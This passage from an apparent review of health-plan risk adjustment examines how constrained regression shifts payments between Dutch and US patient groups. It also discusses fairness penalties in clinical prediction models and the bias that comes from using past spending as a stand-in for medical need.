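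The right overpayment is hard to set because it depends on how many cases go unrecorded. In the diabetes example, if only a tenth of the patients had the diagnosis on record, the payment for each recorded patient would have to be $62,000. A regulator who misjudged that share would get the payment badly wrong, and a small amount of extra coding would be very expensive. Ellis also points out that the method may require payments below zero for healthy people. Constrained regression makes the problem easier because it needs only reliable averages for the whole group.

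Overpayment can also favour some insurers over others. If one insurer's Parkinson's patients are mostly above the 181-dose threshold and a competitor's are mostly below it, the first gains and the second loses, although both provide the same care. Van Kleef and colleagues note that this conflicts with another aim of risk adjustment, letting insurers compete on equal terms.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that insurers may choose the cheaper patients within the flagged group. After Medicare began adjusting payments for diagnoses in 2004, Brown and Duggan found that private plans enrolled people with higher risk scores than before, but that these people cost significantly less than others with the same scores. The government's overpayments to the plans increased. Costs vary more among people with high predicted spending, so insurers gain more by finding the cheaper ones. This is only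 indirect evidence about constraints, because Medicare was not overpaying for diagnoses on purpose. Raising the payment for a diagnosis would make its mild cases even more profitable but reduce the loss on its severe cases, and the Medicare evidence does not show which effect would matter more to insurers.

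## Can a constraint leave behind some of the people it is meant to protect?

A constraint fixes a group's average payment, so it can meet its target while payments for some members of the group fall. Withagen-Koster and colleagues found this when they constrained the 2016 Dutch formula for people who rate their health as less than good. They combined 2013 spending data for the whole population with a large 2012 health survey of adults.

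In the survey described by Withagen-Koster (2022) in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Equalization with Health Survey Information*, people rated their general health and reported chronic conditions, trouble with sight, hearing or movement, anxiety, depression, loneliness, smoking and drinking. Earlier research on risk adjustment had used surveys of 15,000 and 23,000 people. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so averages based on some 380,000 people are about five times as precise as those based on 15,000.

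### Making a survey represent a population

A constraint needs only the group's average spending and characteristics, so a sample is enough to set one. The researchers linked each respondent's answers to that person's spending record, calculated those averages, and fitted the formula to everybody.

However, the respondents had illness flags more often than adults in general, and they cost more on average, at €3,190 each compared with about €2,440. They cost €33 less than the formula predicted, which suggests they were slightly healthier than other people with the same flags.

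Withagen-Koster and colleagues corrected for such differences by raking, which reweights respondents to match the population on one characteristic at a time. For example, a sample might contain 10 younger men, 20 younger women, 30 older men and 40 older women, while each age group and each sex makes up half of the population. Raking first multiplies the younger people by 50/30 and the older people by 50/70, so that each age group counts as 50. The men now count as 38 and the women as 62, so the next step scales each sex to 50. The age groups then count as 49 and 51, and repeating the two steps brings all four totals close to 50.

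Raking requires the population's total for each characteristic but not for every combination. Matching the sample on deaths and spending, as well as on the risk adjusters, helps because very ill people may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire. Raking cannot correct for differences that do not appear in these records, so if people who feel ill respond less often than others with the same flags and spending, the survey's estimates for the group will still be wrong.

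### Who receives the extra money

People who rated their health as fair, poor or very poor cost €5,602 on average, and the OLS formula paid €494 too little per person. People who rated their health as good or very good cost €1,439, and the formula paid €156 too much. The strictest constraint brought both errors to within €1 of zero, and R-squared fell only from 27.9% to 27.6%.

The results look very different when each group is split further by whether a person had any of the formula's seven illness-related adjusters. These cover medicines, hospital diagnoses, medical equipment, repeated high costs, and earlier use of physiotherapy, home care or geriatric rehabilitation. The table shows the average error in each of the four groups. The figures for a 40% correction are calculated from the fact that errors change linearly as the constraint tightens.

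| Self-rated health | Illness flag | Published share | OLS | 40% correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or worse | Yes | 20.2% | −€455 | −€131 | +€356 |
| Fair or worse | No | 7.4% | −€564 | −€582 | −€608 |
| Good or very good | Yes | 21.2% | +€479 | +€608 | +€802 |
| Good or very good | No | 51.2% | +€72 | −€40 | −€209 |

People in poor health without a flag already had the largest shortfall, and the constraint made it slightly larger. Withagen-Koster and colleagues put them at 7.4% of the population, but the true figure is probably nearer 9% of adults, because the published shares appear to describe the respondents before reweighting. After the researchers' adjustments, the errors of the two health groups should cancel. They do if 24% of adults are in poor health, but not if the share is the published 27.6%. Using 24%, the averages in the table give about 9% for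 those in poor health without a flag.

The constraint cannot help these people because the formula cannot distinguish them from healthy people. It pays the same amount for two unflagged people of the same age, sex, region, income source and socioeconomic status, however ill either one feels. By the corrected shares, about half of adults with an illness flag are in poor health, compared with one in eight of those without a flag. The most efficient way to raise the average payment for people in poor health is therefore to pay more for the flags and less for everyone who has none. In the earlier four-cell example, members without the flagged condition lost money for the same reason.

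Unflagged people in poor health lose €44 each, while unflagged people in good health lose €281. The difference must come from the adjusters that do not measure illness directly. People in poor health are presumably older and poorer on average, and the constraint raises payments for characteristics common among them. But using age and income to close the remaining €608 gap would also mean paying far more for healthy people who are old or poor.

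Correcting payments for people the formula cannot identify can make its predictions much less accurate. In an extreme example, a German simulation used a constraint to remove the very large shortfall for people who die during the year. This halved R-squared and reduced the Cummings prediction measure by about four-fifths, according to work by Wuppermann cited in *Vervolgonderzoek constrained regression* (van Kleef, van Vliet and Panturu, 2024), a study for the Dutch health ministry.

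The loss of €44 probably matters less for unflagged people in poor health than the new gap between them and flagged people in poor health. Under OLS, insurers lose money on both groups, and the losses differ by only €109. Under the full constraint, insurers gain €356 on each flagged person and lose €608 on each unflagged one. The constraint removes insurers' reason to avoid people in poor health as a whole, but gives them a much stronger reason to distinguish flagged people from unflagged ones.

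How much this matters depends on whether insurers can act on the distinction between flagged and unflagged patients, and their investment decisions may concern broader groups. Withagen-Koster cites two KPMG reports in which Dutch insurers said they were reluctant to invest in care for groups of chronically ill people whom the formula underpays. As in the earlier Parkinson's example, investing in such care may attract both flagged and unflagged patients.

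That argument is less convincing for self-rated health, because different conditions can lead people to rate their health as poor. An unflagged person who feels unwell may have chronic pain that a family doctor treats, or a condition that developed too recently to produce a flag. These people may not use the specialist services that flagged patients use. An insurer could compete for flagged patients by improving specialist care and still neglect the services unflagged people need.

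*High-risk pooling for mitigating risk selection incentives in health insurance markets* applies survey information to another remedy, a form of risk sharing. Risk sharing reimburses insurers for some of their actual spending, so in principle it can compensate them for an ill person whom the risk adjusters miss.

### Why payments for diabetes overshoot

The constraint also distributes money unevenly between illnesses. The table shows average errors for people who reported ever having had each of four conditions.

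| Condition | OLS | Full correction | Increase in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | −€192 | +€538 | €730 |
| Heart attack | −€456 | +€225 | €681 |
| Stroke | −€811 | −€184 | €627 |
| Cancer | −€433 | −€24 | €409 |

Stroke survivors began with a shortfall four times that of people with diabetes, yet their payments rose by less. The constraint targets self-rated health but neither condition, so the increase depends on which flags people have, not on how underpaid they were. Most people with diabetes take medicines regularly, which probably explains why so much of the extra money reaches them. A constraint that closed only about a quarter of the gap for self-rated health would have removed the shortfall for people with diabetes.

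Overpaying insurers for people with diabetes does not necessarily harm patients. Van de Ven and colleagues would like insurers to advertise that they have contracted the best specialists for a particular chronic disease, but have seen no such advertisement in any country with this kind of market. An insurer that expected to gain €538 on each person with diabetes would have a reason to advertise its diabetes specialists.

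The money comes from payments for healthier people. Payments for people who reported no chronic condition went from €178 too high to €60 too low. Payments for people with an illness flag also became much too high. By 2016 the formula had a risk adjuster for home care, so OLS payments for people who had used home care were right on average. Under the full constraint, they were €1,158 too high.

### How far to tighten the constraint

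To compare different degrees of correction, Withagen-Koster and colleagues calculated a score from the four groups defined by self-rated health and illness flags:

S = Σ |group's total error under the constraint| / Σ |group's total error under OLS|

The score is the earlier measure L with p equal to 1, divided by its value under OLS. A score below 1 means that the constrained formula's errors, added up over the groups, are smaller than those of OLS.

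Of the five corrections the researchers tested, 20%, 40% and 60% scored better than OLS, while 80% and 100% scored worse. The best score was 0.81, for the 40% correction. The published averages and shares imply a score of about 1.45 for the full correction, so by this measure it made the errors about 45% larger than under OLS.

The best correction may not be one of the five that the researchers tried. Each group's error changes linearly, so the score between those steps can be calculated from the same figures. The score is lowest, at 0.78, with a correction of about 26%. At that point the small overpayment for healthy people without a flag has just disappeared. They make up more than half of adults, so each further euro taken from their payments raises the score considerably.

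The choice between 20% and 40% is also less clear than the published results suggest, because both would score about 0.80 with the corrected population shares. The study gives good support for a light or moderate correction over either none or a full one, but the exact percentage depends on details such as the population shares.

Withagen-Koster and colleagues then weighted each group's error by the group's average spending and counted underpayment twice as heavily as overpayment. The best of the five corrections was now 60%, probably because the shortfall for people in poor health with a flag, who cost the most, dominates the weighted score. That shortfall reaches zero at a correction of 56%. A regulator who worries most about poor care for expensive patients would therefore tighten the constraint further than one who treats all errors alike.

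The shortfall of the people whom the constraint leaves behind has little effect on which setting scores best under either version of the score. It is between €564 and €608 at every setting, so it adds nearly the same amount to each total. A regulator who gave this shortfall ten times the weight would prefer a lighter constraint, but no setting would help these people.

### Constraints from doctors' records

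General practitioners' records also cover only part of the population. Dutch patients generally need a GP's referral to see a specialist, so GPs have an unusually complete picture of their health. Van Kleef, Eijkenaar and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting incomplete information in risk adjustment using constrained regression*, used records for about 10% of the population to constrain a formula for 16.7 million people. The diagnoses in these records predicted spending that the Dutch formula had missed, and the constraints moved money to underpaid groups. The researchers split the sample to avoid testing a constraint on the same people whose records determined it.

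A more detailed test followed in *Constrained regression als schattingsmethode voor de risicoverevening* (2023), a study for the health ministry by van Kleef, van Vliet and colleagues. It used GP records for 1.4 million patients, about 8% of insured people, reweighted to match the population. According to these records, 58% of the population had a chronic condition. The formula underpaid for these people by an average of €63 and overpaid for everyone else by €62.

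Constraining the first error to zero turned the second into an underpayment of €23. The two errors should have reached zero together, but the researchers had matched the sample to the 2019 population and fitted the formula to 2020 data. As a result, payments in the sample were about €10 per person below spending before any constraint, and fully correcting payments for the chronically ill left the whole shortfall with everyone else. The survey study's rescaling, described earlier, avoids this problem.

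Like the survey constraint, the GP constraint shifted money towards people with illness flags. The average overpayment for the 32% of the population with a current flag rose from €58 to €213, and the average underpayment for the other 68% rose from €28 to €101. Since 58% of the population had a chronic condition and only 32% had a flag, at least 26% had a chronic condition but no current flag.

Some of those people may have benefited from a newer risk adjuster for past physical illness, which lets the formula pay more for people who were ill in the past but have no current flag. The adjuster covered 46% of the population and accounted for about a fifth of the €1.37 billion in extra redistribution that the full GP constraint produced. People with neither a current flag nor a past-illness flag are in much the same position as the unflagged respondents in the survey study.

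The formula was also less stable under the GP constraint, which relied on partial data. Regional weights changed by an average of €16 between the 2019 and 2020 data with the constraint, compared with €5 without it. The GP file for 2019 contained almost a quarter more patients than the one for 2018 because more practices had passed the quality checks. A change in which practices take part could affect regional averages, though the researchers did not establish that this was the cause. They rated the GP constraint lower for stability and data availability, but higher for validity because it rests on medical diagnoses.

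A constraint based on data for the whole population did just as well. It applied to people whose pharmacy costs had been in the top quarter in at least one of the three previous years. The researchers divided the population by the 109 chronic conditions in the GP records, plus a group with none. The average size of the errors fell from €169 under the unconstrained formula to €89 with the GP constraint and €84 with the pharmacy constraint. The Netherlands adopted the pharmacy version in 2024.

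GP records can still help check how much money a constraint should move. In their 2024 follow-up, van Kleef and colleagues tested constraints based on four other definitions of poor health, each with a 50% and a 100% correction, and compared the resulting payments with spending for people who had a chronic condition in the GP records. Three of the 50% corrections moved too little money to these people, and the 100% correction based on past GP costs moved too much. The other four constraints, like the formula in force in 2024, came close to zero average error. But this check also uses a group average, so a formula can pass it and still underpay for chronically ill people who have no flag.

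## Can several groups be corrected at once?

A regulator with several underpaid groups can write a constraint for each one and fit the formula once. But the formula uses the same adjusters to calculate everyone's payments, so correcting one group changes the payments for the others.

### How corrections interact

Suppose that two groups' average payments have to rise by e₁ and e₂. Regressing membership of each group on the adjusters gives every person two predicted chances of membership. Let r be the correlation between these two predictions across the population, and let z₁ = e₁/D₁ and z₂ = e₂/D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the square roots of the groups' D² values. With total payments fixed, correcting both groups adds a squared error of

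N(z₁² − 2rz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − r²)

If r is zero, this is the sum of the two separate costs. A positive r means that the same flags are common in both groups, so higher payments for those flags help both. If the two separate costs are equal, an r of 0.5 makes the cost of correcting both groups only a third higher than the cost of correcting one. With an r of −0.5, correcting both costs four times as much as correcting one, because each correction takes money away from the other group.

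Van Kleef and colleagues corrected Dutch payments for home-care users and physiotherapy users one at a time. Correcting payments for either group also raised them for the other, by amounts that imply an r of roughly 0.56. Their figures imply that closing both gaps together would have lowered R-squared by about 0.5 percentage points, only slightly more than closing the physiotherapy gap alone.

Even a group with accurate payments may need a constraint, because correcting other groups can push its payments too high. In the Dutch survey study, the constraint for self-rated health turned a small shortfall for people with diabetes into a large surplus. Keeping a second group's payments unchanged while correcting the first multiplies the loss of fit by 1/(1 − r²). The loss is a third larger when r is 0.5 and more than five times as large when r is 0.9.

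Clinical prediction models show similar side effects. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, predicted which patients would drop out of addiction treatment and which would die of sepsis. Narrowing the gap in error rates between the sexes could widen the gap between racial groups, and vice versa. Correcting the gaps in sequence favoured whichever was corrected first, while correcting them together gave more balanced results. The order cannot matter in a constrained linear regression, because only one set of payments meets all the constraints at the lowest squared error.

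### Four illnesses in the Marketplace formula

In *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems* (2020), McGuire, Zink and Rose added constraints for cancer, diabetes, heart disease and mental illness to the US Marketplace formula at the same time. The journal version is *Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems* (2021). The study used 2017 claims for 5 million privately insured adults, whose spending averaged $6,683, and tested every formula by five-fold cross-validation.

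McGuire and colleagues started with the 2019 formula, which had 94 variables based on diagnoses and another set based on prescriptions. It paid 83% of actual spending for people with heart disease and 81% for people with mental illness, leaving shortfalls of about $3,400 and $2,300 per person. It also gave insurers a reason to encourage prescribing, since a single prescription could add thousands of dollars to a payment. The researchers therefore removed the drug variables and looked for other ways to keep payments accurate.

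One of these was reinsurance, which reimburses insurers for part of the cost of their most expensive members. In this study it covered 80% of a person's spending above a threshold, set so that reinsurance made up about 1% of all payments. To include its effect, the researchers calculated "payment system fit", which is R-squared with the insurer's whole payment, including reinsurance, in place of the prediction. They likewise calculated each group's ratio by dividing all payments for the group by its spending.

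| Formula | R-squared | Payment system fit | Cancer | Diabetes | Heart disease | Mental illness | Wider groups closer to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 formula | 36.8% | 36.8% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | |
| No drug variables, reinsurance, OLS | 40.0% | 55.7% | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| The same, ratios constrained to 2019 levels | 40.3% | 55.6% | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 4 of 17 |
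| The same, ratios constrained to 1 | 36.4% | 52.7% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 15 of 17 |

Reinsurance accounts for the entire gain in individual fit. Removing the drug variables, which add only about 2 percentage points to R-squared, and adding reinsurance raised payment system fit from 36.8% to 55.7%. Constraining the four ratios to 1 then lowered it to 52.7%. The constraints also lowered R-squared by 3.6 points, from 40.0% under OLS with reinsurance to 36.4%. McGuire and colleagues compare the 36.4% with the original 36.8% and call the fall negligible, but the 36.4% describes spending after reinsurance, which is easier to predict.

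This loss is larger than the half-point loss in Zink and Rose's study of a single group. Spending seems to have had a standard deviation of about $25,000 in their smaller sample from the same database. If the same was true here, a 3-point loss of payment system fit corresponds to a typical payment change of about $4,300 per person. *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research* points out that a regulator may still prefer the constrained formula if it reduces the most harmful selection incentives.

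The constraints account for nearly all the improvement in group averages. When the researchers set the targets at the 2019 ratios, the resulting ratios exceeded them by at most 0.02, probably because reinsurance was added to the constrained predictions. Changing the targets to 1 raised the ratio from 0.84 to 1.02 for heart disease and from 0.81 to 1.01 for mental illness.

Basing reinsurance on an insurer's loss on a person, instead of the person's total spending, raised payment system fit from 52.7% to 53.2% with the ratios constrained to 1. The four ratios stayed the same.

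### Effects on the 17 wider illness groups

McGuire and colleagues also checked 17 broad categories of illness, such as digestive diseases and injuries. The 2019 formula underpaid for all of them. Constraining the four ratios to 1 brought 15 of the 17 closer to accurate payment, compared with 4 when the ratios stayed at their 2019 levels. The ratio for circulatory diseases improved most, from 0.87 to 0.99. The ratios for pregnancy complications and conditions around birth each fell by 0.01, to 0.86 and 0.85.

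These results are not fully independent, because the categories overlap with the four constrained groups. Among people with a circulatory disease, 62% also had at least one of the four illnesses, compared with about 30% in the two categories that got worse. A category's average can therefore improve because of members who also have, say, depression, while payments for its other members fall. The count of 15 also includes improvements of any size.

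Much of the money came from people with no recorded illness, who made up 14.5% of the sample. The 2019 formula overpaid for them by $2,258 each. That overpayment fell to $2,030 with reinsurance and the ratios held at 2019 levels, and to $855 with the ratios constrained to 1, so the tighter constraints account for most of the reduction. The reduction also suggests that the researchers held total payments fixed, although they describe only the four group constraints.

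### Fewer adjusters

McGuire and colleagues then reduced the number of diagnosis variables with the lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful variables to zero. For each shorter list, they fitted one formula with all four ratios constrained to 1 and another with penalties they had tuned only to match the 2019 ratios.

| Diagnosis variables | Constrained: R-squared | Constrained: payment system fit | Penalised: payment system fit | Penalised: heart disease ratio | Penalised: mental illness ratio |
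|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 36.4% | 52.7% | 55.4% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 33.8% | 50.8% | 54.2% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 38 | 31.8% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 15.1% | 36.9% | 52.0% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 18 | −25.6% | 6.7% | 49.5% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With 49 variables, the constrained formula still has a much higher payment system fit than the 2019 formula, but only because of reinsurance. With 18 variables, its R-squared is negative, probably because none of them marks a psychiatric diagnosis. The formula can then direct money to people with mental illness only through age, sex and flags for other diseases, which are poor indicators of mental illness. Fit recovers as the list grows to include drug psychosis and dependence (at 30 variables) and major depression and bipolar disorder (at 38).

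The penalised formulas avoid the collapse by leaving large shortfalls. With 18 variables, the penalised formula pays only 65% of spending for people with mental illness, less than the 2019 formula did. The two methods had different targets, so the comparison does not show that penalties are safer.

Van Kleef and colleagues later cited this work as an example of constraints replacing adjusters that insurers or doctors could manipulate. But with 18 variables, payments for people with haemophilia, a rare and very expensive bleeding disorder, fell below 30% of their spending. A regulator that drops a flag therefore has to check payments for people who had that flag, as well as for the constrained groups.

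### Patients who belong to several groups

A formula can have zero average error for each of two illnesses and still underpay for people who have both. Suppose that 100 people have heart disease and 100 have a mental illness, with 20 people in both groups. If the formula overpays by $500 for each person with only one illness and underpays by $2,000 for each person with both, the errors within each illness group cancel:

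80 × 500 − 20 × 2,000 = 0

But the 180 people with at least one of the illnesses are overpaid by $222 on average. The shortfall for people who have both illnesses counts in both groups, while the overpayments for people who have one illness count in only one group, so neither constraint would reveal the problem.

*Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined By Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment* (Zink and Rose, 2021) presents a method for finding such combinations. Zink and Rose fitted a version of the 2019 Marketplace formula to a million people in each year from 2016 to 2018. They then used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees to predict the formula's residuals from age, sex and 12 chronic conditions. Each tree repeatedly splits a random sample of people by one attribute at a time, so each of its final branches defines a group, such as people with heart disease and asthma but no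 cancer. They kept the groups that appeared in at least 1% of the trees in every year.

The most underpaid combinations had average shortfalls of $10,000 to $29,600 per person, while none of the most overpaid groups had a surplus above $1,000. The shortfall for people with asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder was up to $12,000. In 2018, the average shortfalls for those three conditions separately were $3,785, $4,903 and $2,770, which total $11,458. A correction that adds a fixed amount for each condition could therefore leave a shortfall for people with all three.

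A search over so many combinations will always find some with large errors by chance. Requiring a group to appear in all three years is a sensible safeguard against this. In Medicare, the same method also found underpaid groups of older people, with shortfalls of around $500, but the groups were different each year. Zink and Rose found no group there that was consistently underpaid or overpaid.

The difference between the two programmes may also reflect when doctors recorded the diagnoses. The Medicare analysis used diagnoses from the year before the spending, while the Marketplace analysis used diagnoses from the same year, so a person in the Marketplace data who had a costly hospital stay was more likely to have several conditions on record. An insurer can act only on costs it expects, so the Marketplace shortfalls probably overstate the incentive to avoid these patients, though insurers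 can predict some of the costs because many of the conditions last for years.

Zink and Rose suggest constraining the payments for specific combinations of groups or adding flags for them, but note that such flags had mixed results in Germany and the Netherlands and sometimes worsened payments for other groups. Small groups also make unreliable targets. If individual spending has a standard deviation of $25,000, the average for 100 people has a standard error of $2,500. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes the same problem in classifying online comments that mention several religions and uses a weighted measure that is less sensitive to rare combinations.

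### When the formula cannot correct every group

Each constraint further limits how the formula's coefficients can be set. In the earlier example, the formula had one adjuster, for a condition that 200 of the 1,000 people had. With total payments fixed, the regulator can choose only how much more to pay for people with the condition than for people without it. To close the $2,400 gap for the first group, in which 60% have the condition, the regulator must increase that difference by $6,000.

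Suppose a second group has 50 people, 40% of whom have the condition, and a shortfall of $3,000 per person. Closing this gap requires an increase of $15,000. No formula can close both gaps, so the regulator has to choose between them or accept a compromise.

| Rule | Increase in the difference | First group's average error | Second group's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the first group only | $6,000 | $0 | −$1,800 |
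| Correct the second group only | $15,000 | +$3,600 | $0 |
| Smallest squared errors, weighted by group size | $7,000 | +$400 | −$1,600 |
| Smallest squared errors, groups weighted equally | $7,800 | +$720 | −$1,440 |
| Smallest worst error | $9,000 | +$1,200 | −$1,200 |

Weighting by size gives priority to the larger group because more people are affected. The worst-case rule does the most for the small group but overpays for the large one. An insurer's incentive to avoid a person depends on the loss per member, which is a reason to use equal weights or the worst-case rule. But estimates for small groups contain more random error, so a worst-case rule can change everyone's payments to correct a gap that exists only by chance.

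Real formulas have many more adjusters, so exact conflicts are rare. Near-conflicts are more likely. They occur when two groups have almost the same mix of flags but need corrections of different sizes. Constraints can then meet both targets only by making extreme changes to the weights on the few flags that differ between the groups. Closing only part of each gap, or using penalties instead of constraints, would make these changes less extreme.

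### One penalty per group

For a continuous outcome such as spending, the loss function of Nakamoto and colleagues, with its separate penalty for each group, amounts to

Σₖ (Yₖ − Ŷₖ)² + Σ_g λ_g(NC_ref − NC_g)

where NC_g is the net compensation of group g, NC_ref is that of the reference group, and λ_g is the weight for group g. One of their two examples also includes a lasso penalty on the size of the coefficients.

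The weights cannot be set one at a time, because each weight λ also affects groups with similar characteristics. In the Dutch data, a penalty that raised the average payment for physiotherapy users by €1 would also have raised it for home-care users by about 93 cents. This is a good reason to search over whole sets of weights, as Nakamoto and colleagues do. The score used to choose the best set can combine the groups' unfairness in three ways: an average weighted by group size, an average that counts every group equally, or the largest value for any group.

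They tested the method on a model that predicts the risk of kidney failure rather than spending. The data covered 67,901 American patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, of whom 2,817 developed kidney failure in 2019. They measured unfairness as the gap in sensitivity (the share of actual cases that the model identifies) between a minority group and white patients. The model did not use race or ethnicity to make predictions.

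For yes-or-no outcomes, the penalty changes how much each patient counts when the model is fitted. Missing a future case counts as a more serious error than usual if the patient is in an underserved group, and a less serious one if the patient is white. Patients in two penalised groups receive both increases, so the method can handle overlapping groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Gap, Black patients | Gap, Hispanic non-white patients | Gap, Asian patients |
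|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| Average weighted by group size | 95% | 39% | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Worst case, fairness weight 0.2 or 0.3 | 95% | 32% | 4 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| Worst case, fairness weight 0.1 | 95% | 27% | 4 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| Worst case, fairness weight 0.4 or more | 90% | 31% | 6 points | 3 points | 0 |

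Weighting by size removed the gaps for Black and Hispanic patients but left most of the gap for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the sample. The worst-case scores helped Asian patients more, but the models then identified fewer cases overall. A smaller gap is a poor result if it comes mainly from missing more cases among everyone else. Equal group weights gave the best result according to the paper's text, but weighting by size did according to its results table. The table fits better with the large gap that remained for the smallest group.

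The evidence for Asian patients is limited because only 104 of them developed kidney failure. The fall in their gap from 15 to 10 points represents about five patients. The results for Black patients are also inconsistent. Without a penalty, the listed sensitivity is 38% for both Black and white patients, which would mean no gap, yet the reported gap is 6 points.

Nakamoto and colleagues conclude that the best models improved fairness with no appreciable loss of overall fit. The small rise in sensitivity is better evidence for this than accuracy, because a model that predicted kidney failure for nobody would be right for 96% of patients.

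In the simulations, the choice of average mattered only when group sizes differed greatly. When the groups made up 1%, 20% and 37% of the population, targeting the worst case reduced the largest gap by 7 percentage points more than weighting by size did, but it also lowered accuracy by 4 points more.

### Why earlier clinical penalties did worse

An earlier study of fairness penalties in medicine had much less favourable results. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks on hospital and insurance records to predict outcomes such as death, long hospital stays and readmission. They tested six types of penalty, each at ten strengths, on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. The penalties almost always made predictions worse within groups.

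There were exceptions. One penalty improved readmission predictions for Black patients. The chance that the model ranked a patient who was later readmitted above one who was not rose from 66% to 69%. In another case, a strong penalty slightly increased the disparity it was supposed to reduce.

The main difference from risk adjustment is that Pfohl and colleagues penalised differences between groups' predictions, either among all patients or among patients with the same outcome. Before any penalty, their models' predicted risks were already close to the actual rates in each group, so making the predictions more alike tended to move them away from those rates. By contrast, a spending formula that underpays for a group starts with a large average error for that group, and correcting it moves the group's average prediction towards its actual spending.

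Pfohl and colleagues' method may also have made the trade-offs look worse. They acknowledge that constraints, which are possible with neural networks, might have reduced accuracy less than penalties did.

Their warning about predictions within groups still applies to spending. In the four-cell example, fully closing the group's gap nearly doubled the squared error across its two cells. McGuire and colleagues report average errors for each illness, but not how well their constrained formulas predict spending among people with that illness.

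## What if a group's past spending was itself too low?

A payment that matches a group's past spending is too low if members struggled to get care, as in the earlier example of patients who could not find a clinic. Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019), in *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, point out that insurers can cause this underspending. In their extreme case, insurers that lose money on people with cancer restrict care so severely that these patients cost only $1,000 a year. A formula fitted to those records then pays $1,000 per patient, so insurers still have a reason to restrict care.

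Bergquist and colleagues describe a loop in which payments influence the care that insurers arrange, and spending on that care determines later payments. With R for payments and X for spending,

X = f(R) and R = g(X)

where f is the health system's response to payments and g is the payment formula. Both equations can hold indefinitely at a level of care that is far too low. The loop is weaker in Medicare Advantage because CMS fits that formula to spending in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. But poor access to care lowers spending there too.

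### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known evidence comes from a different use of spending predictions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm ranked people by predicted spending and did not use race.

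The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues traced this difference to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Comparing overall averages would have hidden the gap, because the Black patients were sicker and cost more ($8,442 against $7,540).

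The researchers then trained new algorithms on the same hospital's records. Among the patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the algorithm predicted cost, compared with 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. A version that predicted a mixture of cost and health removed most of the bias by one measure.

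A payment formula cannot simply predict illness instead of spending, because it has to produce an amount of money. Low past spending kept Black patients from getting extra help in the hospital programme, whereas in risk adjustment it makes them profitable for insurers if the payment formula ignores race.

### Why zero error would cut some payments

The Medicare formula pays insurers roughly the average cost of diabetes for every patient who has it. If Black patients with diabetes receive less care than others, they cost less than that average, and their insurer keeps the difference. In that case, the weight γ that a flag for the group would receive is negative, so the group's shortfall, given earlier as γ(1 − a), becomes a surplus.

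McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment*, found that Medicare's formula overpredicted annual spending for Black and Hispanic beneficiaries living at home by $376 to $1,264. These groups were in worse health and had more trouble with everyday functioning than white people with similar risk adjusters, so a lower need for care is unlikely to explain their lower spending.

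*Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* found a similar pattern among nearly 2 million Medicaid enrollees in three states. Black enrollees had lower spending than white enrollees and received less of the recommended care for acute and chronic conditions, but they used emergency departments much more. The differences remained large among patients of the same doctors and institutions. However, Black enrollees had higher rates of preventive screening.

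A constraint that set each group's average error to zero would remove the surpluses. In the Medicare data that Reitsma and colleagues used, the constraint would cut payments by $691 for each Black person, $1,088 for each Hispanic person and $1,513 for each Asian or Pacific Islander person. Most of the money would go to insurers of white people. Adding flags for race would have the same effect.

McWilliams and colleagues conclude that payments for disadvantaged groups should exceed the groups' current spending, and that the purpose of risk adjustment is not to predict spending accurately. *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* likewise argues that payments should cover the cost of meeting people's needs rather than match past spending that may have been unfair.

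### Changing the spending data before fitting

Bergquist and colleagues proposed correcting the data instead of the regression. They raised the recorded spending of everyone in a chosen group by 10%, then fitted the usual formula while keeping total payments equal to actual total spending. They tested this on 1.5 million Medicare beneficiaries, using 2010 diagnoses to predict 2011 spending.

Their first group was the 22% of people with a mental illness, for whom payments based on OLS were $607 too low. The table compares average payment errors under their method, under a constraint that sets the group's average error to zero, and under a formula with three extra psychiatric flags.

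| Illnesses | OLS | Spending raised 10% | Constraint | Extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness only | +$415 | +$748 | +$1,058 | +$623 |
| Mental illness and cancer, diabetes or heart disease | −$1,026 | −$257 | −$434 | −$789 |
| At least two of cancer, diabetes and heart disease | −$32 | +$29 | −$148 | −$115 |
| Diabetes only | +$677 | +$426 | +$481 | +$608 |
| Heart disease only | −$101 | −$214 | −$256 | −$170 |
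| Cancer only | +$217 | −$2 | +$12 | +$162 |
| None of the four | +$273 | −$56 | +$68 | +$217 |
| R-squared | 11.38% | 11.32% | 11.35% | 11.39% |

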